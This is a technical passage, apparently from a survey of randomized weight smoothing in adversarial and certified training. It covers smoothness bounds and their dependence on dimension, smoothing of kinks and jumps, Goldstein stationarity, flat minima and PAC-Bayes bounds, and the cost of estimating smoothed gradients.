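The two rows agree when $u = \sigma\sqrt d$. In high dimensions, the two kinds of noise are also nearly the same. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and 10 million weights, a Gaussian noise vector has length about 3.2, which varies by less than 0.001 between draws. A random point in a ball of radius 3.2 almost always lies close to the surface, so it has nearly the same length.

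This example also shows how weak the error bound becomes in a large network. Each weight moves by about 0.001, but the bound allows the loss to change by up to $3.2G$. Reducing the bound to $0.01G$ would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.000003, which would raise the smoothness constant from $1000G$ to about $316{,}000G$. With a single weight, $\sigma = 0.01$ gives an error bound of $0.01G$ and a smoothness constant of $100G$.

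Some papers give a much larger smoothness constant for Gaussian noise. Lin, Zheng and Jordan (2022), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, quote $G\sqrt d/\sigma$, which would make Gaussian noise look worse than uniform noise by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Nesterov (2011) proves a bound of this form, $2G\sqrt d/\sigma$, in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*. His proof multiplies the difference in losses by the full length of the noise vector, about $\sigma\sqrt d$, but the calculation above needs only the vector's component along one direction. Nesterov's bound is correct but loose. In the example with 10 million weights, it gives $6.3$ million $G$, compared with $800G$ from the sharper bound.

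### Smoothing a single kink

The function $|\theta|$ has the simplest possible kink, and its smoothed versions have exact formulas. With Gaussian noise,

$$\mathbb{E}|\theta+z| = \theta\big(2\Phi(\theta/\sigma)-1\big) + 2\sigma\,\varphi(\theta/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its distribution function. The slope is $2\Phi(\theta/\sigma)-1$, which is the chance that the noisy weight is positive minus the chance that it is negative. The curvature is $2\varphi(\theta/\sigma)/\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed function equals 0.080 at $\theta = 0$ and has curvature 8.0 there.

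Uniform noise between $-u$ and $u$ replaces the tip of the V with a parabola:

$$\mathbb{E}|\theta+z| = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\theta^2+u^2}{2u} & \text{if } |\theta|\le u,\\[2mm] |\theta| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For $u = 0.1$, the value at zero is 0.05 and the curvature is $1/u = 10$. The parabola meets the straight lines at $\pm u$ with matching slopes, but the curvature drops from 10 to 0 at those points. The Gaussian version has no such jumps in curvature, and it never exactly equals $|\theta|$, though the gap soon becomes negligible away from zero.

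| $\theta$ | Original value | Gaussian, $\sigma=0.1$ | Slope | Uniform, $u=0.1$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.38 | 0.063 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.68 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.202 | 0.95 | 0.200 | 1 |

Smoothing also stops gradient descent from bouncing back and forth across kinks. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run on $|\theta|$ that starts at 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. On the Gaussian version, it moves to 0.012, then to 0.002, and converges to zero. On the uniform version, it happens to reach zero in one step.

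The robust loss of a linear classifier under an $\ell_\infty$ attack has a kink of this kind for every weight because of the term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$. This term is easy to smooth on its own. *Anchored Langevin Algorithms* (2025) notes that the Gaussian average of $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of $\mathbb{E}|\theta_i+z_i|$ over all weights. When $\sigma = 0.1$, averaging therefore adds 0.080 per weight to the norm at $\theta = 0$, while the curvature there along each axis is 8.0 regardless of the number of weights.

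The formula for $\|\theta\|_1$ does not carry over to weight smoothing, because weight smoothing averages the whole logistic loss. This loss is convex in its exponent, so its average is at least as large as the loss computed from the averaged exponent. At each kink, Gaussian noise spreads the jump of $2\varepsilon s$ in the derivative over a range of about $\sigma$ on either side, where $s$ is now the average probability of the wrong class on attacked inputs. This adds curvature of roughly $0.8\,\varepsilon s/\sigma$, which is at most about 0.25 for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\sigma = 0.1$.

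### Why the dependence on dimension remains

For both kinds of noise, the product of the error bound and the smoothness constant is $G^2\sqrt d$, whatever the noise scale. Duchi and colleagues prove that a better analysis could not remove the $\sqrt d$. Their example averages two functions. The first is $G\|\theta\|$, which rises in every direction from zero, so noise raises its value there by about $G$ times the length of the noise vector. The second has a kink across a single direction, so only the component of the noise in that direction smooths it. That component is smaller than the full length of the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

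Other smoothing methods avoid the $\sqrt d$, but they are hard to compute. The Moreau envelope replaces the loss at $\theta$ with the smallest value of $L(w) + \|w-\theta\|^2/(2\rho)$ over all $w$, where $\rho$ sets the amount of smoothing. This works well for convex functions and adds no dependence on dimension. For non-convex functions the result is generally not smooth, but a double application, called Lasry–Lions regularisation, does give a smooth function. For a loss with $G = 1$ and an error of at most $a$, the smoothness constant of the Lasry–Lions version is of order $1/a$, compared with $\sqrt d/a$ for random noise. Computing the Lasry–Lions version requires solving a non-convex optimisation problem at every set of weights.

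Kornowski and Shamir (2021), in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that no efficient smoothing method can avoid a smoothness constant that grows with the dimension $d$. Their result covers methods that estimate the smoothed gradient from values and derivatives of the loss at nearby points, where the number of points is at most polynomial in $d$. If those points lie within a distance of order $a$, the smoothness constant must be at least of order $\sqrt d/a$, up to logarithmic factors. Lasry–Lions regularisation would therefore need exponentially many evaluations. The proof also assumes that the method treats all flat regions alike, which standard methods do.

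The proof uses a staircase-shaped loss that rises along one randomly chosen direction, with about $\sqrt d$ flat steps. A method without access to this direction samples points in directions almost perpendicular to it. Near the middle of a step, all those points lie on the flat part, so the estimated gradient is close to zero. But the smoothed loss must rise as much as the staircase does, so its gradient has to grow and shrink again between one step and the next, over a distance of about $1/\sqrt d$. This requires a large smoothness constant.

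The dependence on dimension affects optimisation as well as the bounds. Kornowski and Shamir show that the number of iterations gradient descent needs on the smoothed function grows with $\sqrt d$ in the worst case. Both the bounds and this result describe the hardest Lipschitz functions. If a trained network's loss changes sharply along only a few directions in weight space, the noise will change it by far less than $G\sigma\sqrt d$.

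### What changes without convexity

Averaging over the noise never lowers a convex loss, so minimising the smoothed loss minimises an upper bound on the original. Without convexity, the smoothed loss can be above or below the original. For example, $-|\theta|$ is zero at $\theta = 0$, but its Gaussian average there is −0.080 when $\sigma = 0.1$. The error bounds above still hold in both directions, since their derivation uses only the Lipschitz property. The bound on the smoothness constant does not need convexity either.

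In certified training, the smoothed loss is no longer an upper bound on the robust loss. It averages the upper bounds for networks with weights near $\theta$, and this average can be lower than the robust loss at $\theta$.

Averaging also changes what an optimiser can find. For a function with kinks, the usual substitute for a point with zero gradient is a Clarke stationary point, where some weighted average of the limits of nearby gradients equals zero. At the kink of $|\theta|$, for example, the slopes −1 and 1 average to zero. But Kornowski and Shamir prove that, for general Lipschitz functions, any algorithm guaranteed to get close to an approximately stationary point of this kind needs a number of steps exponential in $d$. In their hard example, the only such points lie in a flat region at the end of a narrow channel, which takes up so little of the space in high dimensions that an algorithm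 is unlikely to find it.

Lin and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition due to Goldstein. A point $\theta$ is Goldstein stationary with tolerance $\gamma$ if some weighted average of the gradients at points within distance $u$ of $\theta$ has length at most $\gamma$. For the function $|\theta|$ with $u = 0.1$, the point $\theta = 0.05$ meets this condition even with $\gamma = 0$, because the slopes within that distance include both −1 and 1, which can average to zero.

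Weight smoothing fits this condition well. Lin and colleagues prove that the gradient of a loss smoothed uniformly over a ball of radius $u$ is the equally weighted average of the gradients in that ball, which is one of the averages in Goldstein's definition. An optimiser that brings the norm of the smoothed gradient below $\gamma$ has therefore found a Goldstein stationary point of the original loss. Gaussian noise is less convenient because it has no maximum length, so the average includes gradients from arbitrarily far away. *Zeroth-Order Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization via Gaussian Smoothing* (2025) shows that the smoothed gradient still approaches the set of Clarke gradients as the noise shrinks to zero.

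Kornowski and Shamir object that a Goldstein stationary point need not look stationary in any intuitive sense. For example, the function $\theta_1\cos(\pi\theta_2)$ has gradient $(1, 0)$ at $(5, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ at $(5, 1)$. These gradients cancel, so the midpoint $(5, 0.5)$ is Goldstein stationary for $u = 0.5$ with zero tolerance. Yet the gradient there has length 15.7, and the nearest true stationary point is 5 units away. Gradient descent on the smoothed loss would not stop at this point, because the equally weighted average of the gradients within 0.5 of it still has length about 11. A small smoothed gradient is a stronger condition than Goldstein's, though the published guarantees are usually stated in Goldstein's terms.

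The guarantees are too weak to predict how training a real network will go. For a method that uses only loss values, Lin and colleagues bound the number of evaluations by a quantity of order $d^{3/2}/(u\gamma^4)$ when $G$ is fixed and $u$ is small. Halving the tolerance $\gamma$ multiplies this by 16, and for 10 million weights $d^{3/2}$ alone is about 32 billion. Lin and colleagues also cite a gradient-based method whose bound has no factor of $d$.

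All these results assume that a single Lipschitz constant holds everywhere, which is unrealistic for a network with several layers. If the output contains a product of two weights, $\theta_1\theta_2$, its gradient is as long as the weight vector $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and has no upper limit. Xia, Lin and Deng (2025), in *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing*, replace the constant with a local bound $G(\theta)$ on the size of the gradient, together with a limit $g(\theta, r)$ on how much that bound can change within distance $r$. For noise from a ball of radius $u$, the error is then at most

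$$u\,\big(G(\theta) + g(\theta, u)\big).$$

For $\theta_1\theta_2$ at a weight vector of length 10, this gives 1.01 when $u = 0.1$. The smoothness constant also becomes local, but it keeps the factor $\sqrt d/u$. Xia and colleagues still obtain Goldstein stationary points, using on the order of $d^{5/2}/(u\gamma^4)$ evaluations up to logarithmic factors, and a more elaborate algorithm lowers this to $d^{3/2}/(u\gamma^3)$. They need an extra assumption to keep the weights from growing without bound.

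### Losses with jumps

The certified losses that jump have no Lipschitz constant at all. Balauca and colleagues prove that Gaussian smoothing makes even such a loss infinitely differentiable, provided that for some $\delta$ between 0 and 2,

$$|L(\theta)| \le C\exp\big(\|\theta\|^{2-\delta}\big)$$

for some constant $C$. They also prove that the smoothed loss is Lipschitz if the weights stay within a bounded region. Another part of the theorem concerns the sharpness of local minima.

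The growth condition ensures that the average exists. For every $\sigma$, the Gaussian density, which falls like $\exp(-\|z\|^2/(2\sigma^2))$, eventually shrinks faster than any loss satisfying the condition can grow. A loss of $\exp(\theta^2)$ violates the condition, and its Gaussian average is infinite once $\sigma$ reaches about 0.71. Cross-entropy on a ReLU network satisfies it easily, because the network's outputs grow no faster than a power of the size of the weights. The upper bounds from DeepPoly also satisfy it, because the lines that bound each ReLU have slopes between 0 and 1.

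The one-weight network of Balauca and colleagues shows what smoothing does to a jump. DeepPoly's lower bound on the network's output is 1 for $w \le 0$ and $w$ for $w > 0$. After Gaussian smoothing it becomes

$$\Phi(-w/\sigma) + w\,\Phi(w/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(w/\sigma),$$

with slope

$$-\frac{\varphi(w/\sigma)}{\sigma} + \Phi(w/\sigma).$$

The term $\Phi(w/\sigma)$ is the average of the ordinary slopes, which are 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The other term comes entirely from the jump, and an average of ordinary gradients at noisy weights misses it.

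Without smoothing, gradient descent from $w = 0.05$ stepped across the jump and got stuck. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope at that starting point is −2.8, so at the same learning rate of 0.1 the first step moves away from the jump to $w = 0.33$. The run then settles near $w = 0.17$, where the original bound is 0.17. The original bound is closer to zero just to the right of the jump, so smoothing has shifted the minimum. A smaller $\sigma$ would shift it less but make the slope near the jump steeper.

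Reducing the noise does not remove the error at the jump. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the smoothed bound at $w = 0$ approaches 0.5, halfway between the values on the two sides, but the original bound there is 1. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) proves that Gaussian smoothing recovers the original value in the limit wherever the function is continuous. A loss with jumps therefore has no counterpart of the bound $G\sigma\sqrt d$ that holds at every set of weights.

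A loss with jumps also needs more smoothing for the same result. Andrieu, Chopin and colleagues (2025) show in *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes* that when the jumps are of limited size, the gradient of the smoothed loss can be of order $1/\sigma$, and the smoothness constant is of order $1/\sigma^2$ instead of $1/\sigma$. Halving $\sigma$ therefore multiplies the bound on the smoothness constant by four. Uniform noise is less suitable here because averaging once turns a jump into a ramp with a kink at each end. Andrieu and colleagues note that earlier work with uniform noise averaged twice to get a differentiable function.

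They also analyse training runs in which the noise shrinks over time. If the optimiser has exact gradients of the smoothed loss, those gradients converge to zero as long as the learning rate falls faster than $\sigma^3$. For a Lipschitz loss, the learning rate only has to fall faster than $\sigma$.

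## Why the smoothed loss is expected to lead to flatter minima

Weight smoothing rounds off kinks and jumps, which makes the loss easier to descend, and it may also change which minimum the optimiser reaches. The smoothed loss at a point depends on the loss around it, so a minimum with steep sides close by has a higher smoothed loss than an equally deep minimum in level surroundings. Researchers have made this precise in terms of the curvature of the loss, the width of its basins, and a bound on the loss on new data.

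### A penalty on curvature

Suppose for now that the loss has second derivatives, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix that contains them. For a small noise vector $z$,

$$L(\theta+z) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top z + \tfrac12 z^\top H z.$$

The linear term averages to zero because the noise is symmetric. In the quadratic term, products of different noise entries also average to zero, and the square of each entry averages to $\sigma^2$. This leaves

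$$L_\sigma(\theta) \approx L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along all the weight axes, so smoothing penalises total curvature. For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $u$, the factor $\sigma^2$ becomes $u^2/(d+2)$.

The noise scale sets how much extra loss the optimiser will accept in return for lower curvature. Consider two minima, one slightly deeper and the other much flatter:

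| Minimum | Loss | Trace | Smoothed loss, $\sigma=0.003$ | Smoothed loss, $\sigma=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.10 | 2000 | 0.109 | 0.20 |
| Flat | 0.12 | 200 | 0.121 | 0.13 |

The flat minimum has the lower smoothed loss at the larger noise scale but not at the smaller one. The two minima have equal smoothed loss at $\sigma = \sqrt{2\times 0.02/1800} \approx 0.0047$, where the difference in penalties equals the difference in unsmoothed loss.

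Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, found traces of this size, between about 3,600 and 28,600, after fine-tuning an image network on six datasets with ordinary training. When they added Gaussian noise to fine-tuned networks, the average rise in loss was within 3% of what the trace predicts. Training with plain weight noise improved test accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on three datasets, about as much as accuracy varied between runs. They suspect the gain was small because the random estimate of the penalty was too noisy, not because penalising the trace is useless. These experiments used the ordinary loss, so they do not test the expansion on a robust loss.

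A lower trace does not always mean a flatter loss, because curvature can be negative. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, split the Hessian into two parts. Writing $f$ for the network's outputs and $J$ for their derivatives with respect to the weights,

$$H = J^\top \big(\nabla_f^2 \ell\big) J + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k}\,\nabla_\theta^2 f_k.$$

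For cross-entropy, the part containing $J$ never has negative curvature. The sum over outputs can have either sign, and it vanishes only when the network fits the data so well that changing its outputs no longer lowers the loss. Many analyses therefore drop the sum. Adversarially trained networks often fit their attacked training data poorly, so the sum may matter more for them. Noise can then lower the trace by making some curvatures more negative, without flattening the steep directions. Dauphin and colleagues found that penalising only the part containing $J$ worked about as well as penalising the size of the gradient, whereas weight noise, which penalises both parts, often fails to help.

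At a kink the Hessian does not exist, and software can hide the problem. Dauphin and colleagues point out that standard implementations set the second derivative of a rectified linear unit to zero everywhere, although an infinitely narrow spike of total area 1 would describe it better. A computed trace therefore misses the kinks that noisy weights cross. For a continuous loss that does not grow too fast, an exact formula avoids the problem by using the curvature of the smoothed loss:

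$$L_\sigma(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac12\int_0^{\sigma^2} \mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 L_{\sqrt t}(\theta)\big)\,dt.$$

At the kink of $|\theta|$, for example, the curvature under noise of variance $t$ is $0.80/\sqrt t$, and the integral gives a penalty of $0.80\sigma$. Penalties at kinks are thus proportional to $\sigma$, whereas those from ordinary curvature are proportional to $\sigma^2$. When the noise is small, the penalty at a kink is far larger than an estimate based on the trace.

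### Narrow basins disappear first

The trace describes the loss only very close to a minimum. For larger noise, the width of the basin matters. Take a loss with one weight that equals −1 within a distance $p$ of zero and 0 everywhere else. After Gaussian smoothing, the depth at the centre is

$$2\Phi(p/\sigma) - 1.$$

The well keeps 99.7% of its depth if $p = 3\sigma$, 68% if $p = \sigma$, and only 8% if $p = \sigma/10$. Smoothing can therefore almost remove a narrow well while hardly changing a wide one next to it.

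Balauca and colleagues use such wells to prove a lemma about sharpness. They define the sharpness of a minimum as the largest difference between its loss and the loss elsewhere in the widest interval around it that contains no other local minimum. This measures the depth of a basin more than its curvature. Their proof builds the basin by stacking wells of different widths. Smoothing makes every well shallower, so it also makes the basin shallower.

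The lemma covers a loss with one weight and a symmetric basin, though Balauca and colleagues remark that asymmetric wells would extend the proof to other shapes. It also assumes that $\sigma$ is small enough for the loss outside the basin to have a negligible effect. This last assumption is restrictive, because noise that removes bad minima usually does so by averaging over several basins. Consider the rippled bowl

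$$L(w) = w^2 - 0.1\cos(20w), \qquad -1 \le w \le 1.$$

The minimum at $w = 0$ has a sharpness of about 0.23, because other minima lie close on either side. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.2$ removes the ripples and leaves a single bowl. The interval now extends to ±1 and the sharpness rises to about 1, so the smoothed loss has a sharper minimum by this definition, even though it is much easier to optimise.

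In high dimensions, the cutoff between basins that survive smoothing and those that vanish can be abrupt. Suppose a basin is a ball of radius 1 in a space of 10 million weights. At $\sigma = 0.0003$, nearly every noise vector has length about 0.95 and stays inside. At $\sigma = 0.00035$, nearly every one has length about 1.11 and lands outside, so the basin has almost no effect on the smoothed loss at its centre. Real basins are not balls, and their survival depends more on their width in most directions than on their width in any one.

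Basins also vanished when Balauca and colleagues smoothed the DeepPoly loss of the convolutional network described earlier. An undesirable local minimum remained at $\sigma = 10^{-6}$ but was gone at $5\times10^{-5}$. At $5\times10^{-4}$ the curve was almost flat, and the minimum of the underlying loss had disappeared too. Smoothing favours wide basins only over a limited range of noise scales, and larger noise erases them as well.

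### A bound on the loss on new data

Even if smoothing finds flat minima, these are useful only if they generalise. The usual theoretical argument that they do comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average test loss of a randomly drawn network. They require a prior distribution $P$ over the weights, chosen without looking at the training data. After training, one can pick any other distribution $Q$. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, apply a version of the bound to the robust loss. With high probability over the draw of the training set,

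$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim Q}\big[L_{\text{test}}(\theta')\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim Q}\big[L(\theta')\big] + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + C.$$

Here $L_{\text{test}}$ is the expected robust loss on new data, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from the prior. The constant $\beta$ is usually proportional to the number of training examples, and $C$ does not depend on $Q$.

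To connect the bound with weight smoothing, centre the prior on weights $\theta_0$, such as the initial ones, and centre $Q$ on the trained weights $\theta$. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[L_{\text{test}}(\theta+z)\big] \le L_\sigma(\theta) + \frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2\beta\sigma^2} + C.$$

The first term on the right is the smoothed loss. Suppose training moved the weights a distance of 10 and $\beta$ is 50,000. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the distance term is 10, which makes the bound useless for a ten-class problem, where uniform guessing has a loss of 2.3. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the term is only 0.1, but the smoothed loss must then stay low under ten times as much noise, which is possible only at a flat minimum. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that a small bound requires both a low average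 loss under noise and a small distance from the prior.

This argument needs no derivatives, so kinks and jumps do not invalidate it. But it has several gaps:

- The bound concerns networks with noisy weights, while the network in use has weights $\theta$. Without convexity, its test loss can be higher than the average over noisy copies.
- Weight smoothing lowers only the first term. It does nothing to limit the distance from the prior.
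- If a PGD attack computes the training loss, the bound covers only the same attack on new data. A stronger attack can still succeed.

Some versions also require a loss with a fixed maximum, which cross-entropy does not have.

Wang and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective for a single set of weights. With a prior centred on zero and a noise scale of $\sigma_0$, they replace the average over $Q$ by its second-order expansion and get

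$$L(\theta) + \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 L(\theta)\big).$$

This combines weight decay with the trace penalty derived above. The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, but in the networks studied, the largest eigenvalue was much greater in magnitude than the most negative one.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the ordinary test loss at $\theta$ itself. The bound grows with $\sqrt{\alpha r^2/N}$, where $r$ limits the size of the weights and $\alpha$ limits the trace for every example and for all weights that training might have chosen. Finding one flat minimum therefore does not lower $\alpha$. The proof also requires second derivatives that change gradually, which rules out kinks.

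### Flat in which loss, and in which directions?

A flat minimum of the smoothed loss can be sharp in the original loss. In the rippled bowl above, the smoothed loss has curvature 2 at $w = 0$, but the original has curvature 42. Reversing the sign of the cosine leaves the smoothed minimum at zero but makes zero a local maximum of the original loss. The smoothness bounds of the previous section therefore cannot establish that a trained network is in a flat region of the original loss. Establishing this requires measuring the original loss around the final weights.

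A small trace can also coexist with high curvature in one direction. Suppose the loss has curvature 200 along one direction and none along the rest. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ raises the loss by only 0.01 on average, but a move of 0.1 along the curved direction raises it by 1. Worst-case weight perturbation searches for such directions, while random noise rarely points along them. In practice, the trace and the largest curvature often fall together. Compared with other flatness-seeking methods, a modified noise method by Zhang and colleagues lowered the trace by an average of 15.8% and the largest curvature by 9.7%.

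### Rescaling the weights

The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues applies to the curvature penalty too. In a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, suppose the two layers contribute $T_1$ and $T_2$ to the trace. Multiplying the first layer's weights by $a$ and dividing the second's by $a$ changes the total to

$$\frac{T_1}{a^2} + a^2\,T_2.$$

With $T_1 = T_2 = 1000$, choosing $a = 10$ raises the trace from 2,000 to about 100,000. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the curvature penalty grows from 0.001 to 0.05, even though the network computes the same function. Noise of a fixed size therefore pushes the optimiser to balance the layers, which lowers the smoothed loss without improving robustness.

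Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. If both contributions are positive, the trace cannot fall below $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$, which is 2,000 in this example. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) makes the same point about the largest curvature.

Batch normalisation removes the limit, because it cancels the overall size of the weights before it. Doubling those weights leaves the outputs unchanged and divides the curvature by four, so training with noise of a fixed size can lower the smoothed loss just by enlarging the weights. One remedy is to scale the noise with the weights. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) does this by making the noise on each convolutional filter proportional to the filter's norm.

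Scaled noise has a different weakness, which an example from *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) helps to show. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer changes all the class scores equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. But this can make the layer's norm arbitrarily large, along with a flatness measure that multiplies curvature by that norm. Noise proportional to the norm would also grow, making the network look sharper even though its predictions are the same. Adding the vector doesn't affect noise of a fixed size, though rescaling the layers still causes problems for it.

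### Flatness and robustness in trained networks

The most direct evidence that flat minima of the robust loss generalise comes from Stutz and colleagues. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training, using seven-step PGD attacks of radius 8/255. They estimated their average-case flatness measure, which is lower for flatter minima, from ten random weight changes per network.

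Across all models, the correlation with the robust test loss was 0.85 for this measure but only 0.54 for the worst-case measure. The table shows a selection of their networks. Robust error is the percentage of test images misclassified under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The flatness values were measured at the end of training.

| Training method | Average-case flatness | Robust error at the end | Robust error with early stopping |
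|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data | 0.32 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 54.3 | 53.6 |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks wide valleys | 0.28 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 61.2 | 54.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 62.8 | 54.6 |

Flatter networks were generally more robust at the end of training, but Entropy-SGD, the flattest in the table, was far from the most robust. With early stopping, its error was 56.9%, compared with 54.6% for plain adversarial training. Seeking flatness evidently limited the damage from robust overfitting but did not produce a better network at the best point in training. Early stopping also led to flatter minima, so the two methods may have partly the same effect.

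The correlation of 0.85 also overstates the link between flatness and correct predictions, because it uses the robust loss instead of the robust error. Stutz and colleagues observe that when the loss is above about 2.3, lowering it mostly makes wrong predictions less confident and corrects few of them. For example, label smoothing, which trains the network towards less confident predictions, cut the flatness measure almost in half compared with plain adversarial training but lowered robust error by only 1.6 percentage points.

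### Recent disputes over the link

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) also relates flatness to confidence. For cross-entropy, the curvature with respect to the last layer's weights contains the factor $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. This factor is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whether or not it is right. Along PGD attacks on ordinarily trained networks, curvature rose to a peak at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The adversarial examples ended up in flat regions where the network was confident in the wrong class.

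They also flattened networks after training by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant. With a factor of 50, the loss barely changed along most of an attack path and then rose sharply. But multiplying all class scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest, so this flattening cannot have corrected any prediction.

Walter and colleagues nevertheless derive a guarantee that flatness protects a neighbourhood of each training example, but Opazo shows that the proof fails. It omits the gradients of individual examples, which cancel out at a minimum of the average loss but need not each be zero. In a three-example counterexample, changing an input from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by more than 210 times what the guarantee allows. In trained CIFAR-10 networks, the omitted gradient term was typically about ten times the curvature term when the last layer's input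 changed by 0.1% of its length.

Both results undermine the idea that low curvature in itself protects a network. They do not contradict the measurements of Stutz and colleagues, who studied the robust loss of adversarially trained networks and used much larger weight changes. Work on ordinary generalisation raises similar doubts about flatness. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* shows that a network can reach a flat region just by driving its training loss towards zero, without generalising. It also proves that, under further assumptions, flatness does imply generalisation in certain regions of the data. In synthetic tasks, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds sharp and flat models that both generalise perfectly, and proposes that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function.

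Adversarial training can produce networks that are both sharper and more robust than others. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compared one shared model with groups of models that exchange weights only with their neighbours. With large batches and strong attacks, the shared model sometimes reached a flatter minimum but was less robust. The paper attributes this to optimisation, since the shared model had also reduced its training loss less. Weight smoothing with too much noise can also produce a flat minimum with a high robust loss, which is of little use.

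## Estimating the gradient of the smoothed loss, and its cost

The smoothed loss of a neural network has no closed form, so training has to estimate its gradient by sampling. Duchi and colleagues do this in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* by drawing several noise vectors, computing a gradient at each noisy point and averaging the results. In adversarial training with sample count $m$, one update then has five steps:

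1. Take a minibatch and draw noise vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$.
2. For each $j$, set the weights to $\theta + z_j$ and run the inner attack against that noisy network.
3. Hold the attacked inputs fixed and compute the gradient $g_j$ of their average loss at $\theta + z_j$.
4. Average the gradients to get $g = \frac1m\sum_j g_j$.
5. Restore the clean weights and update them, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda g$, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate.

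Each step computes gradients at the noisy weights $\theta + z_j$ but updates the clean weights $\theta$, so the noise vectors do not accumulate across steps. In certified training, the upper bound at $\theta + z_j$ replaces the attack. Balauca and colleagues call this first-order estimator randomized gradient smoothing, or RGS.

### Fresh or shared attacks

Running the inner attack once per noisy copy is expensive. A cheaper variant attacks the clean network once and uses the same attacked inputs for all $m$ gradients. But an input $x'_\theta$ that is worst for the clean weights need not be worst for a noisy copy, so

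$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(\theta+z,\, x'_\theta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{x'}\, \ell(\theta+z,\, x')\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the smoothed robust loss, which the shared attack underestimates.

Sharing one attack across the noisy copies can also undo the smoothing. Suppose the loss is $\theta x'$ and the attacker can choose any $x'$ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0.05$, the attack on the clean weight is $x' = 1$. If every noisy copy uses this input, every gradient is 1, and the gradient still jumps to −1 when $\theta$ becomes negative. If each copy is attacked separately and $\sigma = 0.1$, the copies with negative weights have gradient −1, and the average gradient is 0.38. The average loss is 0.090 with separate attacks and 0.050 with the shared one, which is the same as the unsmoothed loss.

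A shared attack therefore smooths only the kinks and curvature that the network has at a fixed input, such as those from rectified linear units. It does not smooth the kinks that arise when the worst input switches. If the worst input moves gradually, a shared attack also omits the curvature that this movement adds to the robust loss.

The error from reusing old attacks after the weights move depends on the noise scale. When Wu and colleagues plotted the robust loss far from the trained weights, reusing old attacks badly underestimated it. Liu and colleagues found nearly identical attacks after moving the weights a short way in opposite random directions. To check whether reuse is accurate at a given noise scale, one can compute the loss with both old and new attacks on a few minibatches.

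### Counting passes

Here, a pass means running the network forward and backward once for every example in the minibatch. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that adversarial training without noise takes $K+1$ passes per update.

| Training step | Passes | With $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without noise | $K+1$ | 11 |
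| $m=4$, fresh attacks | $m(K+1)$ | 44 |
| $m=4$, one shared attack | $K+m$ | 14 |

The difference is large in practice because adversarial training is already slow. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that training a large network on CIFAR-10 with seven-step attacks took about four days on one GPU. Using four copies of the network, with fresh attacks for each, would have taken about 16 days.

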